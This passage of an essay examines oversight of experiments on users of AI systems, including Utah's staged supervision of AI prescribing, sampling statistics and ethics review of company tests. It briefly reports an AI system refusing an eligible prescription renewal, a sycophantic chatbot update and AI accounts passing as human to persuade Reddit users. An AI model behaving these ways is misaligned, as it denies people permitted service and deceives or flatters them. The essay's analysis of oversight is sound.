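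The university stood by the approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that the ethics committee promised stricter oversight. These penalties may deter others, but they came too late to protect the people in the experiment. Because the results were withheld, the public learned little from the risk those people took. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, calls the study unethical but defends independent experiments on technology companies' products, which are often the only way to find out what those products do to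 people.

A company that personalises an assistant can do everything the Zurich researchers did except pass the AI off as human. It can infer a user's age and politics from old conversations, try different ways of persuading them and keep whatever works. Consent should therefore cover what the assistant infers about a user as well as how it behaves, because someone may be happy for it to try a blunter tone but not to guess their religion to do so.

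### Utah: supervision that loosens with experience

Utah has approved two pilots in which an AI system prescribes drugs. The first began in January 2026, with a system from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. The second began on 5 October 2026. It allows a system from Nolla Health to prescribe a new acne treatment without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of supervision:

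1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, a doctor checks a sample each week.

This resembles dose escalation, with the system's independence as the dose. The stages limit how many people an early fault can reach, but a clean record at each stage is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true rate of serious events is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper limit,

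*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. If the true rate were higher than this limit, so clean a record would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Patients without a serious event | 95 percent upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 500 patients without a serious event, the true rate could still be 0.6 percent. Serious reactions to acne creams are probably much rarer than that, so the pilot would probably pass this test even if the system's judgement were unsound.

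The first 100 patients also provide little evidence about whether the system can be trusted alone, because a doctor can correct its mistakes before they reach anyone. Excluding them, the upper limit after the 500th patient is 0.75 percent. How often the doctor overruled the system is a more useful figure from the first stage. If this happened five times in 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 2 to 11 percent. Utah should decide in advance how many overruled prescriptions would postpone the second stage, so that the decision to loosen supervision depends on the results as well as the number of patients.

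Weekly samples detect common faults more reliably than rare ones. Suppose the doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week. If a software update makes 5 percent of prescriptions unsafe, the first week's sample has a 64 percent chance of including one, and two weeks' samples have an 87 percent chance. If only one prescription in 1,000 is unsafe, a year of samples has a 35 percent chance of including no unsafe prescriptions. Patients therefore need an easy way to report a bad reaction. After any update that could change its prescribing, the system should go back to the first stage, because the earlier patients used a different version.

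Accounts of the Doctronic pilot differ on what reviewers count, which affects the faults they are likely to find. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, then a random sample of about 10 percent. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says the first 250 patients are reviewed in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The pilot covers 192 drugs, so 250 renewals in total would average little more than one per drug. Reviewing 250 in each class is much more likely to reveal a fault that affects, say, only blood pressure drugs.

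Doctronic's fallback is more cautious than the coin flip in Oralytics. When the system doesn't renew a prescription, the patient can talk to a doctor by video. This happened to the reporter who tried it for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), although the prescription was normally eligible. Unnecessary refusals take up doctors' time, but they are much less dangerous than unsafe renewals.

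The legal arrangement may be a useful model for other products, but only those that need a legal exemption. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic. In return, the company accepted safety checks and agreed to report regularly to the state, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. Utah could offer this because prescribing without a licence is normally illegal. A company that wants to make its assistant more flattering needs no exemption, so the state has nothing to offer in exchange for supervision.

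### Why most company tests need no approval

In the United States, the main federal rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, apply to studies that federal agencies carry out or fund. Separate rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices. The Common Rule defines research as work meant to produce generalisable knowledge, and a company can argue that a test to choose between two versions of its product is not meant to do that. Maryland applies the federal rules to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it, but a company can make the same argument there.

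Facebook's best-known experiment shows how large the gap in ethical review is. For a week in 2012, the company showed 689,003 users fewer positive or fewer negative posts to find out whether this changed the emotions they expressed. Two of the three researchers who published the results in 2014 had worked on the study at Cornell University. Cornell decided its ethics committee didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

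The same experiment can therefore need ethics approval at a university but not at a company. Kirk and colleagues submitted their trials of AI warmth to two ethics bodies and obtained consent from every participant. A company could assign the same five levels of warmth to a million users under its ordinary terms of service. Informed consent requires a description of the particular risk and a way to refuse it without losing the product, and those terms rarely provide both.

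Letting an algorithm run the experiments makes review more important. In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues argued that systems which experiment on people autonomously raise urgent ethical questions, particularly where large populations depend on them for services such as transport. In an ordinary A/B test, at least one employee chooses the two versions and can reconsider them, whereas a bandit algorithm chooses what to try on each user, thousands of times a day, without anyone considering the individual choices. On the page for a related project, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation*, Microsoft says there has been very little debate about how such experiments affect people.

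### Approving a range of behaviour

Oralytics shows that an ethics committee can review a learning algorithm by approving limits on its actions, since no committee could approve every action. Its committee approved a trial in which the algorithm was free to learn but could choose only whether to send a prompt, for 70 days, within limits on the probability of each choice.

Reviewers could treat an assistant the same way. Suppose a company wants its writing assistant to learn how bluntly to criticise each user. It could ask an outside committee to approve the mildest and bluntest settings, the users to exclude, the harms to measure and the number of harms that would stop the experiment. The algorithm could then adapt to each user without further permission, but the company would have to return to the committee before adding a harsher setting or a new kind of behaviour, such as commenting on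 the user's character. The committee should also approve the outcome the algorithm learns from, so that it isn't users' approval alone.

Users could consent to the same range rather than to each test, because people who are asked every time would soon click "yes" without reading. For small changes, such as the layout of a menu, a general notice and a way to opt out should be enough. For behaviour that could affect someone's health, relationships or beliefs, the company should experiment only on people who have opted in. These volunteers may be hardier or more enthusiastic than other users, so a good result among them may not hold for everyone else.

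Frequent updates are harder to deal with. If about 3,000 people use a version and none suffers a particular serious harm, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate of that harm is about 0.1 percent. The count starts again with each version that could change the risk. A large company can find 3,000 people in minutes, but if detecting dependence takes 100 days and the company changes the assistant's personality every six weeks, no version will complete its test. A committee could require the company to keep one consenting group on the same version for the whole period, and to make no further change to the assistant's warmth or flattery until the results are in.

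### Cost, delay and the dislike of experiments

Companies object that review would slow them down, which is a reasonable objection for most tests. If a company runs 10,000 tests a year and a committee spends two hours on each, review takes 20,000 hours, or about eleven people working full time, mostly on button colours and loading speeds. Suppose instead that the committee reviews only tests involving behaviours on an agreed list of sensitive ones. If that is one test in 50, it could spend 20 hours on each and need only about two people. The company would have to sort the tests itself, so the committee should check a random sample of those it classed as harmless.

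Delay can also harm users. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions within days of launching the sycophantic update, and requiring a committee's permission first would have helped nobody. Investigators can lower the dose in a trial without asking anyone, and a company should likewise be free to withdraw a behaviour or return to a setting that has already passed its tests.

Rules that apply only to experiments have a subtler problem. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies in which 5,873 participants judged decisions such as how a hospital should remind doctors of safety steps. Participants often accepted either of two options for everyone but objected to randomly assigning people to one or the other to find out which was better. Some seemed to think that an experiment needed consent but a policy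 imposed on everyone did not, and some seemed to think that experts should already know the answer. No single explanation accounted for the whole effect.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) disagree. In *Critical Condition*, they found that people disliked a company's experiment about as much as its worst option, which suggests they objected to the option rather than the experiment. This fits the Zurich case, where posing as an assault survivor would have been offensive even if nobody had measured the effect.

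If Meyer and colleagues are right, a company can avoid criticism by giving an untested change to everyone at once. That is worse for users, because more of them are exposed and the company has no comparison group for detecting harm. Review should therefore depend on what the change could do to people, regardless of whether the company gives it to 1 percent of them or all of them.

Recent state laws take small steps in this direction. Utah's HB 452, passed in 2025, gives makers of mental health chatbots a legal defence in some cases if they adopt a written policy that includes testing before release and regularly afterwards. California's SB 243, signed the same year, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This requirement is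 the nearest equivalent to adverse-event reporting, but it counts only referrals, so a company whose chatbot failed to notice suicidal users would report a low number.

Neither law requires an outside committee to approve a change before users receive it. The DETOUR Act, a federal bill first introduced in 2019, would have required the largest online platforms to obtain informed consent and a review board's approval for psychological experiments on their users. But the consent requirement applied to dividing users into groups for an experiment, so a platform could have avoided it by giving everyone the same untested change.
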